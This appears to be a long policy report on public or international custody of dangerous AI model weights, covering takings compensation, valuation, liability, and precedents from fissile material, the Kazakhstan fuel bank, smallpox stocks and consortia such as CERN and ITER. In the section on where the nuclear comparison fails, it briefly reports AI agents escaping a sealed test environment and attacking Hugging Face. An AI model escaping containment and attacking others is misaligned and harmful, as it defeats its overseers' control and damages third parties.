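The government doesn't always have to pay for property it destroys in an emergency. On December 31, 1941, the US Army demolished oil companies' terminals in Manila as Japanese troops entered the city. The government later paid for fuel and transport equipment that the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government owed nothing for the terminals, because the Army had destroyed them to keep them from the enemy.

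*Caltex* would help a government that deleted a model just before a foreign intelligence service could steal it, but would be much less help to one that wanted to keep the model and run it. It would also be hard to call an audit several years after release an emergency.

Public safety is a similarly limited reason to deny compensation. In 1887, the Supreme Court let Kansas ban brewing without compensating a brewer whose building lost most of its value. In 1928, it let Virginia order owners to cut down cedar trees that carried a disease of apple trees. Neither state wanted the property for itself, so the cases support an uncompensated ban on a dangerous model better than an uncompensated transfer.

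A government could try to make private possession of certain models illegal and then collect them as contraband. The US government did something similar with bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire rapidly. In 2018, it classified them as machine guns and told owners to destroy or surrender them without payment. Owners lost their takings claims, largely because Congress had restricted machine guns long before they bought the devices. (The Supreme Court rejected the classification in 2024 for other reasons.) A developer that had lawfully trained its model before any such ban would have a stronger claim.

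The most promising argument for not paying the developer relies on licences. Musser suggests that if a developer must submit information to get a licence, the government should avoid promising to keep that information secret. Some scholars think the absence of a promise is enough to defeat a later takings claim. Others think the government can't make a company give up its property to get a licence.

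Avin's scheme could include a stronger condition, requiring a developer that wanted to train a high-risk model to agree in advance to hand it over if a later audit found it dangerous. The government would compare this with the pesticide registrations after 1978, when companies knew the terms and applied anyway, while the developer would compare it with the raisin programme, which also took the product itself. *Horne* distinguished that programme from rules that make sellers of hazardous substances disclose safety information, and a duty to surrender the model goes well beyond disclosure. Even if a court accepted the condition, it would be hard to apply to existing models, since their developers had no chance to refuse the terms.

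### Why the statute should include a way to get paid

If a court may well call the transfer a taking, the statute should say how the developer can claim compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. One judge in the majority thought disclosure would destroy all of the information's value, while the other applied *Penn Central*. According to Musser, the entire law was lost because it had no procedure for compensation. In *Monsanto*, by contrast, the Supreme Court accepted a system in which companies first went to EPA-supervised arbitration over the value of their data.

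The Constitution lets the government take property if it pays the owner. Federal law already lets owners sue the government for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, and courts rarely stop a taking when the owner can get the money later. A clear compensation procedure would make it more likely that the transfer would go ahead while the developer sued over the price. This is important if the model could be stolen during a long trial. The procedure wouldn't make a seizure lawful if no statute authorised it, since the usual claim for compensation assumes that officials had the power to take the property.

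### What a banned model is worth

Suppose a developer spends $3 billion building a model and expects it to earn $10 billion after running costs, half in each of the next two years. The government then bans its release and later takes it. (All the numbers are invented.)

The cost method gives $3 billion if it counts what the developer spent. An appraiser would more often count what it would cost to build an equivalent model today. If better techniques had reduced that to $1 billion, the developer would get $1 billion.

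The income method discounts future earnings, because money next year is worth less than money now. At a 15% annual rate, the model is worth

5/1.15 + 5/1.15² = $8.1 billion.

If the ban counts and nobody expects it to end, there are no earnings to discount and the result is zero.

The market method values the model at what a willing buyer would pay. Suppose buyers see a one-in-four chance that a rival will make the model worthless before it earns anything. They would pay at most three quarters of $8.1 billion, or $6.1 billion. After the ban, they might see a one-in-ten chance that the government will soon lift it, and pay a tenth of that, or $0.6 billion.

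| Method | Ban ignored | Ban counted |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $3 billion | $3 billion on paper, though nobody would rebuild a model they couldn't use |
| Income | $8.1 billion | Nothing |
| Market | $6.1 billion | $0.6 billion |

American courts normally set compensation at market value. Since developers rarely sell the weights of closed models outright, experts would have to estimate that value from income and cost. Courts compensate the owner's loss, so the model's military value to the government would add nothing unless other buyers would have paid for it. Courts also usually exclude wider damage to the owner's business, such as the loss of researchers who resign after the seizure.

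The largest disagreement would be about whether the ban should lower the price. If the ban was a lawful safety measure in its own right, the government is taking a model that nobody may release, and $0.6 billion is a fair price. But American courts generally ignore changes in value that come from the government's own plan to acquire the property. Otherwise, a city could announce a road, wait for house prices along the route to fall and then buy the houses. If the ban was the first step towards taking the model, the developer should get $6.1 billion.

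A court would look at whether the ban covered every model with similar abilities, how soon the taking followed, and whether officials had already discussed acquiring the model they took. If the government had taken Fable 5 during the 18 days of export controls in June 2026, Anthropic could have argued that officials imposed the controls to lower the price. Freezing a model first and deciding on transfer later would be open to the same argument, because a single law would authorise both steps. A cautious government would value the model as of the day before the freeze. Otherwise, it would have a financial reason to ban models it wanted to own.

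A late transfer would be cheaper for the government. After two years with the model on the market, the developer in the example would already have earned its $10 billion, and the government might owe little for a model that newer ones had overtaken. Avin's exclusivity period therefore lets the developer earn part of its compensation from the model before the transfer.

### Northern Rock and foreign investors

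When Britain nationalised Northern Rock, shareholders' compensation depended largely on how the law required the valuer to treat public support for the bank. The bank had relied on emergency state loans and guarantees since September 2007. The law required the valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn this support and would provide no more, and the compensation rules added the assumption that the bank was in administration, a British insolvency procedure. On those assumptions, the valuer found that the shares were worth nothing, although they had last traded at about 90 pence.

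The shareholders argued that the bank's assets exceeded its debts, and that the state had used assumptions that made their shares worthless. British courts rejected their challenge, as did the European Court of Human Rights in 2012. In its view, shareholders weren't entitled to value that existed only because of public support.

A British law for AI could similarly tell a valuer to assume that nobody may ever release the model. Paying the developer nothing would be harder to defend than paying Northern Rock's shareholders nothing, because the shareholders lost a benefit that taxpayers had provided, while the developer would lose income from something it had built and could have sold. The European Convention on Human Rights normally requires payment reasonably related to a property's value, though it allows less when the public interest is strong enough. Congress has less freedom, because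 American courts treat the amount of just compensation as a question for judges and wouldn't have to accept an assumption written into the statute.

Foreign investors may have another claim under investment treaties, which let them take a government to international arbitration. A typical treaty allows expropriation only if it serves a public purpose, does not discriminate, and comes with payment of the investment's fair market value just before the taking or before news of it affected the price. Many newer treaties add that ordinary regulation to protect public welfare is rarely expropriation, so the parties would again dispute whether a ban was a safety measure or the start of a seizure.

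An investor's protection depends on its nationality. Singapore's state fund GIC has invested in Anthropic, and the US trade agreement with Singapore allows Singaporean investors to take the United States to arbitration. Japan's SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, but no treaty gives Japanese investors the same right. GIC would still own its shares after a transfer, so it would have to prove how much less they were worth without the model. The United States could also invoke an exception for its essential security, which many American agreements let the government judge largely for itself.

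### Liability before and after the handover

Someone who buys a factory doesn't normally become liable for injuries it caused before the sale. Similarly, a developer would remain liable for harm its model had done before the transfer, unless the public body agreed to take over those claims. The developer might then struggle to pay them, having lost its income from the model. If the statute allowed it, a government could hold back part of the developer's compensation to pay victims.

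After deletion, a developer accused of negligence would no longer have the model it needed to test in its defence. The people suing it would have to ask the government for access, which the government might refuse on security grounds. The statute should let court-appointed experts test the preserved model inside the public body's facility. It should also require a record of the model's condition at the handover, because if a hidden flaw from training later caused harm, the developer would blame the new operator for missing it, and the operator would blame the developer.

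Victims would find it harder to recover damages for harm that occurs after the transfer, because the US government can be sued only where it has agreed to be. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 makes the government liable for negligence by federal employees, but with large exceptions for harm suffered in a foreign country, combat in wartime and decisions that involve policy judgement.

The last of these exceptions could cover much of what a public body would do with a model. In 1947, fertiliser from a federal programme exploded in the port of Texas City and killed nearly 600 people. The Supreme Court rejected the victims' claims because officials had made policy choices in planning the programme, and Congress had to pass a special law to compensate the victims. A decision to keep running a useful but risky model looks like a similar policy choice. Victims have a better chance when an employee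 breaks a specific rule, so detailed safety requirements in the statute would make their claims easier to win as well as preventing accidents.

The Act also excludes independent contractors, and private contractors run most national laboratories, including Los Alamos. Victims could sue the contractor instead, but it might share the government's immunity if it had followed official instructions. In Britain, a 1947 law makes the Crown liable for its employees' wrongs, much as a private employer would be.

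Public operation does solve one problem for the developer, the risk that a court orders the model destroyed for copyright infringement. When the US government uses a copyrighted work or patented invention without permission, the owner can generally sue only for money in the Court of Federal Claims. So an author who persuaded a court that the weights contained an illegal copy of a book could get compensation from the government, but not an order to destroy a model it was using.

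A law could guarantee payment without exposing operators to unlimited claims, as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does for nuclear power. Under the act, each nuclear plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, although Congress promises to consider further help. The Energy Department separately indemnifies its own nuclear contractors by paying claims against them.

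An indemnity like the one for contractors would suit a laboratory that ran a dangerous model, since few contractors would accept the job without one. A shared pool would work less well for AI because the United States has only a handful of frontier developers, compared with more than 90 reactors. If six developers paid $166 million each, the pool would hold about $1 billion, the amount of damage at which Anthropic's draft bill would let a court block a single model. One faulty model could also cause harm in many countries at once. An October 2026 opinion article on Common Dreams supports compulsory insurance and compensation funds for frontier AI but argues that no fund can pay for an existential catastrophe after it happens.

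### Karp's claim that the companies want to be nationalised

Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, claimed in September 2026 that AI companies want the government to take them over because they can't afford their potential liabilities. In a CNBC interview quoted in NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*, he said that without nationalisation every one of his clients would sue. He was talking partly about catastrophes and partly about customers' fears that closed models absorb their data and ideas. Asianet Newsable's *PLTR CEO Alex Karp Calls For AI Accountability* reports his argument that only the US government could protect the companies from claims on that scale.

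Karp presented this as "the view that I believe they have" and cited no request from any company. He added that people in business often don't say what they want, which makes his claim hard to disprove, since silence or even a denial would fit it. Three months earlier, he had predicted that nationalisation would become the mainstream position on the American left within two years, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*. According to a Benzinga report from that time, he had spent six months privately warning AI executives about nationalisation and they had largely dismissed him, which would be odd if they secretly hoped for it.

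The companies' public actions don't fit Karp's claim well either. Anthropic went to court to resist government pressure and has reportedly filed for a stock market listing. OpenAI's reported offer of a 5% stake would leave it a private company. Karp himself expects a company's value to collapse if half of it is handed to the government, so shareholders have a strong reason to try something else first.

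Nationalisation is also a poor way for a developer to escape liability. If the government bought the developer's shares, the company would still owe whatever it owed before. If the government took only one model, the developer would still face the old claims but lose the income from that model. A company mainly worried about lawsuits would do better to ask Congress to cap its liability, as Congress did in 1957 for nuclear operators, which stayed private.

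## What happened when governments took custody of other dangerous materials?

In 1946, Congress made the government the owner of all the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb or a reactor. That law is about the closest precedent for transferring ownership of an AI model. The government still owned the enriched uranium that private nuclear operators used when Congress capped their liability in 1957. Governments have also tried to put nuclear material under international ownership. Since the 1980s, only two governments have officially held the smallpox virus.

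### The American monopoly on fissile material

President Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* almost a year after Hiroshima. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it all rights to any fissile material in the country, "now or hereafter produced". Even a small amount of plutonium made in a private laboratory would belong to the commission from the start. The commission had to pay just compensation to anyone whose property it acquired. It could also add new materials to the definition of fissile material. After 60 days, possessing fissile material without the commission's permission was illegal. The commission also became the only lawful owner of plants that could make enough fissile material for a bomb.

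In practice, the Act took very little from private companies. The Army had paid for the plants during the war, and firms such as DuPont had run them under contract. When the commission took over the industry from the Army at the start of 1947, the government already owned it, and there was not yet a private industry that could object.

Others could still use the material after the government took ownership. The Act required the commission to distribute enough for widespread independent research and allowed it to supply hospitals and licensed users. The commission could also let former owners keep possession of material they no longer owned. No applicant could get enough for a bomb, and the commission had to take material back from anyone who broke the safety rules or used it for an undeclared purpose.

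The Act covered knowledge as well. It revoked, with compensation, patents useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and it restricted nuclear information no matter who had worked it out. These restrictions came too late to stop Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who had given the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The secrecy rules also ended wartime cooperation with Britain, which built a bomb anyway and tested it in 1952.

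The commission had trouble keeping track of material too. In 1965, it found that a private fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, couldn't account for about 90 kilograms of government-owned highly enriched uranium. Many suspected theft, but investigators never settled how much, if any, was stolen and how much had ended up in the plant's pipes, floors and waste.

Civilian custody of US nuclear weapons didn't last. Truman refused the armed forces' request to hold them in 1948, but from 1951 presidents transferred them to the military in stages, and by the late 1960s it had all the finished weapons. A civilian agency given custody of a dangerous model by law could also lose it to the military if the model had military uses.

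Congress loosened the monopoly in two steps. In 1954, it let private companies own and run reactors under licence, using fuel leased from the government. In 1964, it let them own the nuclear material too. When Johnson signed the bill on August 26, he called compulsory government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" (Johnson, 1964, *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*). The law ended any title the government held solely because of the ownership rule, according to the US Code notes on CustomsMobile. The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) also preserved all of the commission's existing powers to regulate the material.

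The government therefore gave up ownership after 18 years but kept control, which suggests that ownership had added little to that control. But by 1964 the commission had ten years' experience of licensing private reactors. Outright ownership was a simple rule that officials could enforce at once in 1946, when nobody had such experience. The same reasoning might favour public ownership of a dangerous model for a few years, until a regulator knew how to supervise private holders.

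### Why international ownership failed in 1946

In September 1944, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant predicted that the American lead in atomic weapons would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. American officials favored international control, and in January 1946 the secretary of state appointed a committee of five, chaired by Dean Acheson, to study how it might work. A panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal did much of the thinking, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped most of the result.

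The U.S. State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence.

The report preferred ownership to inspection because inspectors would otherwise have to judge intentions. If countries may run enrichment plants for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds one has to work out what its owner plans to do with it, whereas any plant outside the authority's control is a violation if only the authority may run them. The authority would also spread its plants over several countries, so that a government that seized those on its soil would alert everyone else without gaining a decisive lead. Reserving certain AI models for a public body would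 simplify an inspector's job in the same way, at least once the inspector had found the weights.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen as his representative, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. *The Baruch Plan* kept the earlier plan's international authority and proposed giving it "managerial control or ownership" of all potentially dangerous atomic activities. It added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

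Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then work out controls. The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto and objected to letting a body with a Western majority own and manage part of the Soviet economy.

Each side's plan required the other to take the larger risk first. The Americans would have given up their bombs under Gromyko's plan before they could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans exploded one at Bikini Atoll 17 days after Baruch's speech. The Soviet delegation stressed at the United Nations that the commission's task had been to prohibit atomic weapons as well as to control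 atomic energy.

Better drafting might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. Baruch also had doubts, and in his speech he repeated a warning by the American, British and Canadian leaders that no system of safeguards could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons.

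At the end of December, ten of the UN commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then stalled, and the authority never owned anything. The Soviet Union held its first test about four years after the United States did, roughly as Bush and Conant had expected. A proposal to put the leading country's best AI model under joint ownership would raise the same question of who gives up what first.

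### Euratom owns the fuel but does not use it

A decade later, six European governments did agree on a much weaker form of joint ownership of nuclear material when they signed the 1957 treaty creating the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes "special fissile materials", which include plutonium and enriched uranium, the Community's property. Article 87 gives whoever properly holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safeguards, health and safety rules, and an option for the Community's supply agency to buy it.

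When a power company buys enriched uranium for its reactor, the Community becomes the owner but doesn't pay for the fuel or hold it. The company decides when to burn it. Under Article 89, the Community records the fuel's value in a special account, and the company gets any gain or bears any loss when the price changes.

Community ownership also covers only material under Euratom's safeguards, which exclude material that a country is processing for its defence. France, a founding member, tested an atomic bomb in February 1960, two years after the treaty took effect, so the Community didn't own the most dangerous material in its member countries. A European law on dangerous models could easily include a similar exception, as the EU AI Act does.

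The arrangement has caused fairly little trouble, perhaps because it requires little of anyone. The main dispute was over supply. France stopped following some of the rules on buying through the supply agency, arguing that they had lapsed, and the Court of Justice ruled against it in 1971. Community ownership continues in the EU but ended in Britain when the Brexit transition period closed on December 31, 2020. Under the withdrawal agreement, title to the material in Britain passed to the people and companies that already had the right to use it, and none of it had to move.

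### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, owns a nuclear fuel bank at a metal plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which works in power reactors but not in bombs. It is a last resort for countries that can't buy fuel on the market, meant to give them less reason to build enrichment plants, which could also make material for weapons.

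The IAEA used voluntary contributions to buy the uranium in 2019 from a French company and a Kazakh one, rather than seizing it (Jawerth, *Fully Stocked and Operational*). Governments and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private foundation, pledged $150 million to set up the bank and run it until 2036. The project still took nine years from the IAEA board's decision to the last delivery, partly because of negotiations with the host country and transit agreements with Russia and China.

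The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016) ratified an agreement that gives unusually full protection to the IAEA's uranium on Kazakh territory. Kazakhstan recognises that the IAEA owns and controls the uranium, and promises that no official, court or legislature will search, requisition or expropriate it. The IAEA can add its own locks and seals. Kazakh officials need permission from the agency's head to enter, except for regulatory inspections and emergencies. The plant's operator can enter without permission for its own work but has to log every visit. Kazakhstan pays for the storage, and the IAEA contributes one euro a year.

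According to AsiaNews (2015), a country that draws on the bank must comply with a full safeguards agreement and can't enrich, process or re-export the uranium without the IAEA's consent. No country had requested any when The Astana Times published *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The bank may still be useful, since a reserve can reassure countries that never use it. But without a request, nobody has yet tested whether the IAEA would release fuel promptly to an unpopular government.

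In June 2026, RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reported that Kazakhstan had come up as a possible custodian of Iran's enriched uranium. Its president had offered to help "solely out of goodwill", provided that international agreements backed the arrangement, according to The Astana Times' *Tokayev, IAEA Chief Deepen Nuclear Cooperation Amid Kazakhstan’s Atomic Energy Push* (2026). The existing bank couldn't take the stock under its current agreement, which covers uranium enriched to no more than 4.95% and forbids other uses of the store. The uranium that most worries negotiators is enriched to 60%. Even a custodian with a building, staff and legal immunity would need a new agreement to accept more dangerous material, and an AI custodian set up for one kind of model might have the same problem.

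### Smallpox and the forgotten vials

Smallpox stopped spreading naturally in 1977, but dozens of laboratories still had the virus. In 1978, a photographer at the medical school in Birmingham, England, caught the disease in a building where researchers worked with the virus, and died. The World Health Organization (WHO) pressed laboratories to destroy their stocks or send them to an authorised centre. By the mid-1980s, there were officially two such centres: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow, whose stock Russia later moved to Siberia.

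The consolidation had little legal basis. The WHO recommended it, and governments carried it out. No treaty transferred ownership of the virus, and the WHO never owned it. Researchers at the two centres can still use the virus, and a WHO committee reviews their experiments. In 1996, the WHO recommended destroying the remaining stocks by June 30, 1999, but its member states have repeatedly postponed this, partly because some scientists want the virus for work on vaccines and drugs.

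The Soviet Union, one of the two custodians of the smallpox virus, was also making weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the country had produced the virus by the tonne. Outsiders haven't been able to confirm his figures, but Russia acknowledged in 1992 that an illegal programme had existed. At best, confining the virus to two governments kept everyone else from getting it.

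On July 1, 2014, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist was clearing a shared cold room in Bethesda, Maryland, before a move when he found 12 cardboard boxes that weren't his. According to FDA (2016), they contained 327 glass vials with labels from roughly 1946 to 1964. Six vials were labeled as smallpox virus. The CDC later grew virus from two of the six, so some of it had survived for at least 50 years.

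The building dates from 1968, after the last of the vials was filled, so somebody must have moved them there. The FDA never found out who made them or how they arrived. The scientist had used the room since 1992, and no single person was responsible for everything in it. The FDA concluded that it hadn't carried out a complete inventory in 1980, when the WHO declared smallpox eradicated, or in 2003, when new federal rules on dangerous pathogens gave it another reason to do one.

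The response was also slow. The scientist told a superior within half an hour, but word took about five hours to reach the official responsible for dangerous pathogens. A manager then carried the box to another building by hand, against the packaging rules. The CDC destroyed the smallpox vials in February 2015 in front of WHO observers. For about 30 years, at least three places had held the virus, although the official number was two.

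### Where the comparison with AI models fails

The table compares enriched uranium and the smallpox virus with model weights on the points that matter most to a custodian.

| | Enriched uranium | Smallpox virus | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making more | A plant has to enrich it | A laboratory can grow it | Anyone with access can copy the file |
| Effect of use | Reactors and bombs consume it | A grown stock replaces what researchers use | None |
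| Counting it | By weight, with a margin of error | By vial, though one vial can restart a stock | By file, with no limit on hidden copies |
| Signs of production | Large plants and special equipment | Few outside the laboratory | Large data centres for training, but almost nothing for copying |
| Source of the first stocks | Governments | Patients' samples | Mostly companies |

Uranium and plutonium are harder to count than the table might suggest. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% can't rule out a loss of 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. The measurements do limit how much could be missing, because removing plutonium reduces the plant's stock. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so even an exact check of that file doesn't show how many other copies exist.

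This also weakens the kind of protection the IAEA has in Kazakhstan. If the Kazakh government broke its promise and took the uranium, inspectors would find cylinders missing, and other countries could demand them back. But inspectors might find nothing missing if a host country broke into a server for an hour and copied a model.

Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom and didn't declare it until September 2009. Western intelligence services had already found it by then, since such a plant needs tunnels, thousands of centrifuges and years of work. Training a frontier model similarly takes a very large number of chips and a lot of electricity, so Acheson and Lilienthal's plan might suit training better than storage. An authority could try to own the biggest computing centres, but it couldn't expect to see every hard drive where a model might be stored.

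Who made the first stocks affects whether a custodian gets expert staff, as well as the price it pays. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited the contractors who ran its plants, whereas the people who understood a transferred AI model would still work for its developer.

Critics of the nuclear analogy have mostly objected to uses of it broader than custody of individual models. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is an enabling technology, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. This is a good objection to a public monopoly on AI, because nobody would give one agency control of all engines. It is a weaker objection to custody of a single model that an audit has found dangerous, and governments do take some applications of general technologies away from private owners.

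An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, argues that AI companies can't treat models as a military treats warheads. American nuclear forces aim for "surety", meaning that weapons stay safe, secure and under positive control, while AI companies make money by spreading their products widely and quickly. The article also quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a general capability. Custody would remove part of this difference, because a public body could take a model off the market and keep it in a guarded building, as an army does with a warhead.

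But the article's example of failed surety would still apply to a model in custody. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly sealed environment escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A public body that ran such a model would have to guard against the model's own actions. The Atomic Energy Commission and the IAEA never had this problem with uranium, which can't act on its own.

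The article also compares company executives with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. It considers the president better placed to hold such power, because voters choose him and Congress can impeach him, while executives answer mainly to investors. It adds that many Americans don't want one person to have the power to launch. People who share that worry might not be reassured if custody put a dangerous model under the president's control too.

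### What carries over

The nuclear cases still show that a public body can own a dangerous material while others use it, but the arrangement has to change for model weights. The Atomic Energy Commission and Euratom could leave uranium with its users because inspectors could weigh it, and the commission could hand out amounts too small for a bomb. A model can't be safely handed out in small amounts, because half the file is usually useless and the whole file gives the user everything the model can do. A public owner would have to keep the weights and ration the model's answers, which, unlike uranium, it couldn't recall after giving them out.

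The lessons about timing apply more directly to AI. The United States took ownership of fissile material before a private industry had developed, which limited both compensation and opposition. The Baruch Plan for international ownership failed partly because the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union was racing to build one. Powerful private companies already own frontier AI models, so a government taking custody now would lack the advantage the United States had. Rivalry between states also poses an obstacle similar to the one that helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

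Smallpox is probably a better guide than uranium to what happens after the handover, since a tiny sample is enough to recreate a stock. The FDA called the smallpox vials found in Bethesda "orphaned", meaning their owner had left without destroying them or passing them on, so they may not have been hidden on purpose. A developer could just as easily leave a copy of a model behind, for example when an engineer leaves and an intermediate version stays in a storage account that nobody checks.

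As a remedy, the FDA began to require a named person for every storage unit, an up-to-date electronic inventory, and a check of each departing scientist's materials. A custody law could require the same of a developer before the transfer and of its cloud hosts, including for accounts where nobody expects to find anything. These checks would uncover at least some forgotten copies of a model, but proving that every copy is gone is a separate problem.

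A custody law should also protect people who report what they find. The FDA scientist had little to fear from reporting boxes that weren't his. But if the law made possessing an old copy a serious crime without exception, an engineer who came across one would have a good reason to delete it and keep quiet. If the engineer did that, the public body would never learn that the copy had existed, or whether somebody had already taken it.

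## Could an international consortium own and run a model?

An international consortium could probably own a model, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already owns uranium in Kazakhstan. Running one is harder because the uranium stays in its cylinders until a country asks for some, while the holder of a working model has to decide every day who may use it and for what. Several researchers have designed consortiums for AI, but in almost all of their designs the consortium would build new models rather than take over a dangerous one that a company already has.

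### What a consortium needs before it can hold a model

A consortium first needs legal personality, meaning the law treats it as a person that can own property, sign contracts and sue. Without it, the member states would have to hold the developer's trade secrets jointly in their own names, and it would be unclear who was responsible for keeping them secret. A treaty usually grants this status, and the host state recognises it in its own law.

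The consortium also needs a host state, because the weights have to be on machines in some country, and that state must promise not to search or seize the consortium's property. It needs money and a voting rule that settles who can order a release and who can stop one.

The treaty should give a departing member money or nothing. A partner leaving a joint venture normally takes its share of the assets, but part of a model file is useless, and a full copy would create the second holder that custody is supposed to prevent. The treaty should settle this before any member wants to leave. It should also cover machines that the member has supplied, since a country that takes back its servers might take the weights with them.

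### How CERN, Intelsat and ITER settled these questions

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Their founding agreements differ considerably.

| | CERN | Intelsat | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Convention of 1953 | Interim agreement of 1964, permanent one of 1971 | Agreement of 2006 |
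| Funding | Cash, by national income | Investment, by use of the satellites | Mostly finished parts |
| Votes | One per state | By investment on the board, one per state in the assembly | Unanimity on the largest questions |
| Home | Switzerland and France | Washington | France |
| Leaving | On written notice | On three months' notice | After ten years, but never for the host |

Germany pays about a fifth of CERN's budget and has the same single vote as the smallest member. Large contributors can accept this partly because a hostile majority couldn't do them much harm. CERN's convention requires it to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to make its results generally available. Neither rule would suit a dangerous model, because armies would want it and publishing it would defeat the purpose of custody. Spain left CERN in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, and what it had learned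 there posed no danger to the other members. CERN's legal protection is a more useful precedent. Switzerland agreed in 1955 that the laboratory's premises were inviolable, so Swiss officials can't enter without CERN's consent.

Intelsat began under American control. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, was the US member. It managed the system and started with about 61% of the votes, but on important matters it needed the support of partners with another 12.5% of the votes. The permanent agreement tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites and capped any member at 40% of the board's votes. As other countries used the network more, the American share fell to roughly a fifth by the late 1990s.

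A consortium that copied this rule for a dangerous model would give the most votes to the members that used it most, which is an odd incentive. A consortium can also be privatised. Intelsat's members turned it into a private company in 2001, and its shares traded publicly from 2013 to 2020, according to Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). A custody treaty would have to forbid privatisation, which would put the model back in private hands.

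ITER shows what can go wrong when members contribute parts instead of money. Europe contributes about 45% and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States about 9% each, mostly as parts made by their own industries. This lets every government spend the money at home, but the parts have to fit together, and in 2022 ITER disclosed that sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel didn't match closely enough to weld as planned. It also disclosed that cooling pipes had cracked. The members had expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the reactor to start around 2016. The cost has since passed €20 billion, and the 2024 schedule has research starting in 2034.

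A consortium that only held a finished model would need fewer resources, but it could still end up with chips from one member, a building from another and security staff from a third, with no one in charge of all three. It would be safer for members to contribute cash.

### The designs for AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed the strictest design. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.) MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban training above a computing limit everywhere else and make cloud companies enforce the ban. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI had already released, took about 20 times as many, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for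 AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The ban would therefore have prevented companies from training another model with that much computing.

MAGIC would occupy an isolated, heavily guarded site in a neutral country such as Singapore. *Taking control* (2023), which makes the same proposal, adds security clearances and regular tests for weaknesses. Many countries could join the ban and share the benefits, but few people would have access to the research. Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule and say they don't address whether the plan is politically feasible.

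They also think audits after training come too late, since dangerous abilities could emerge while a model is still in training. Avin's scheme is nearly the opposite, because an audit years after release triggers the transfer. Yet MAGIC would begin by experimenting with the largest models available at the time. The proposal leaves open whether it would train these models itself or get them from their developers. If it got them from developers, it would need a transfer at the very start.

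"CERN for AI" is a looser idea, and Belfield distinguishes a general version from one devoted to safety. In the safety version, governments would fund a shared laboratory to study how to make models safe, rather than to build the most powerful ones. Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed something similar in 2023, called the AI Safety Project. Such a laboratory has the best reason to accept a dangerous model, because it needs dangerous models to study. But researchers can study a model through controlled access to the developer's servers, so the laboratory wouldn't necessarily own the model. Secrecy isn't a problem for physics laboratories, which publish their results, but Bostrom doubts that a civilian AI project could keep secrets with staff from all over the world, some of them perhaps under diplomatic protection.

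Belfield himself explores a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allied countries share the costs and get access according to how much they pay (and which, he admits, is notorious for delays and overruns). The partnership would grow in five phases:

1. The governments agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
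2. The partnership builds a computing centre and trains a frontier model there.
3. If that works, it buys the next generation of chips and trains a larger model.
4. Private and national projects join it, because chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership.
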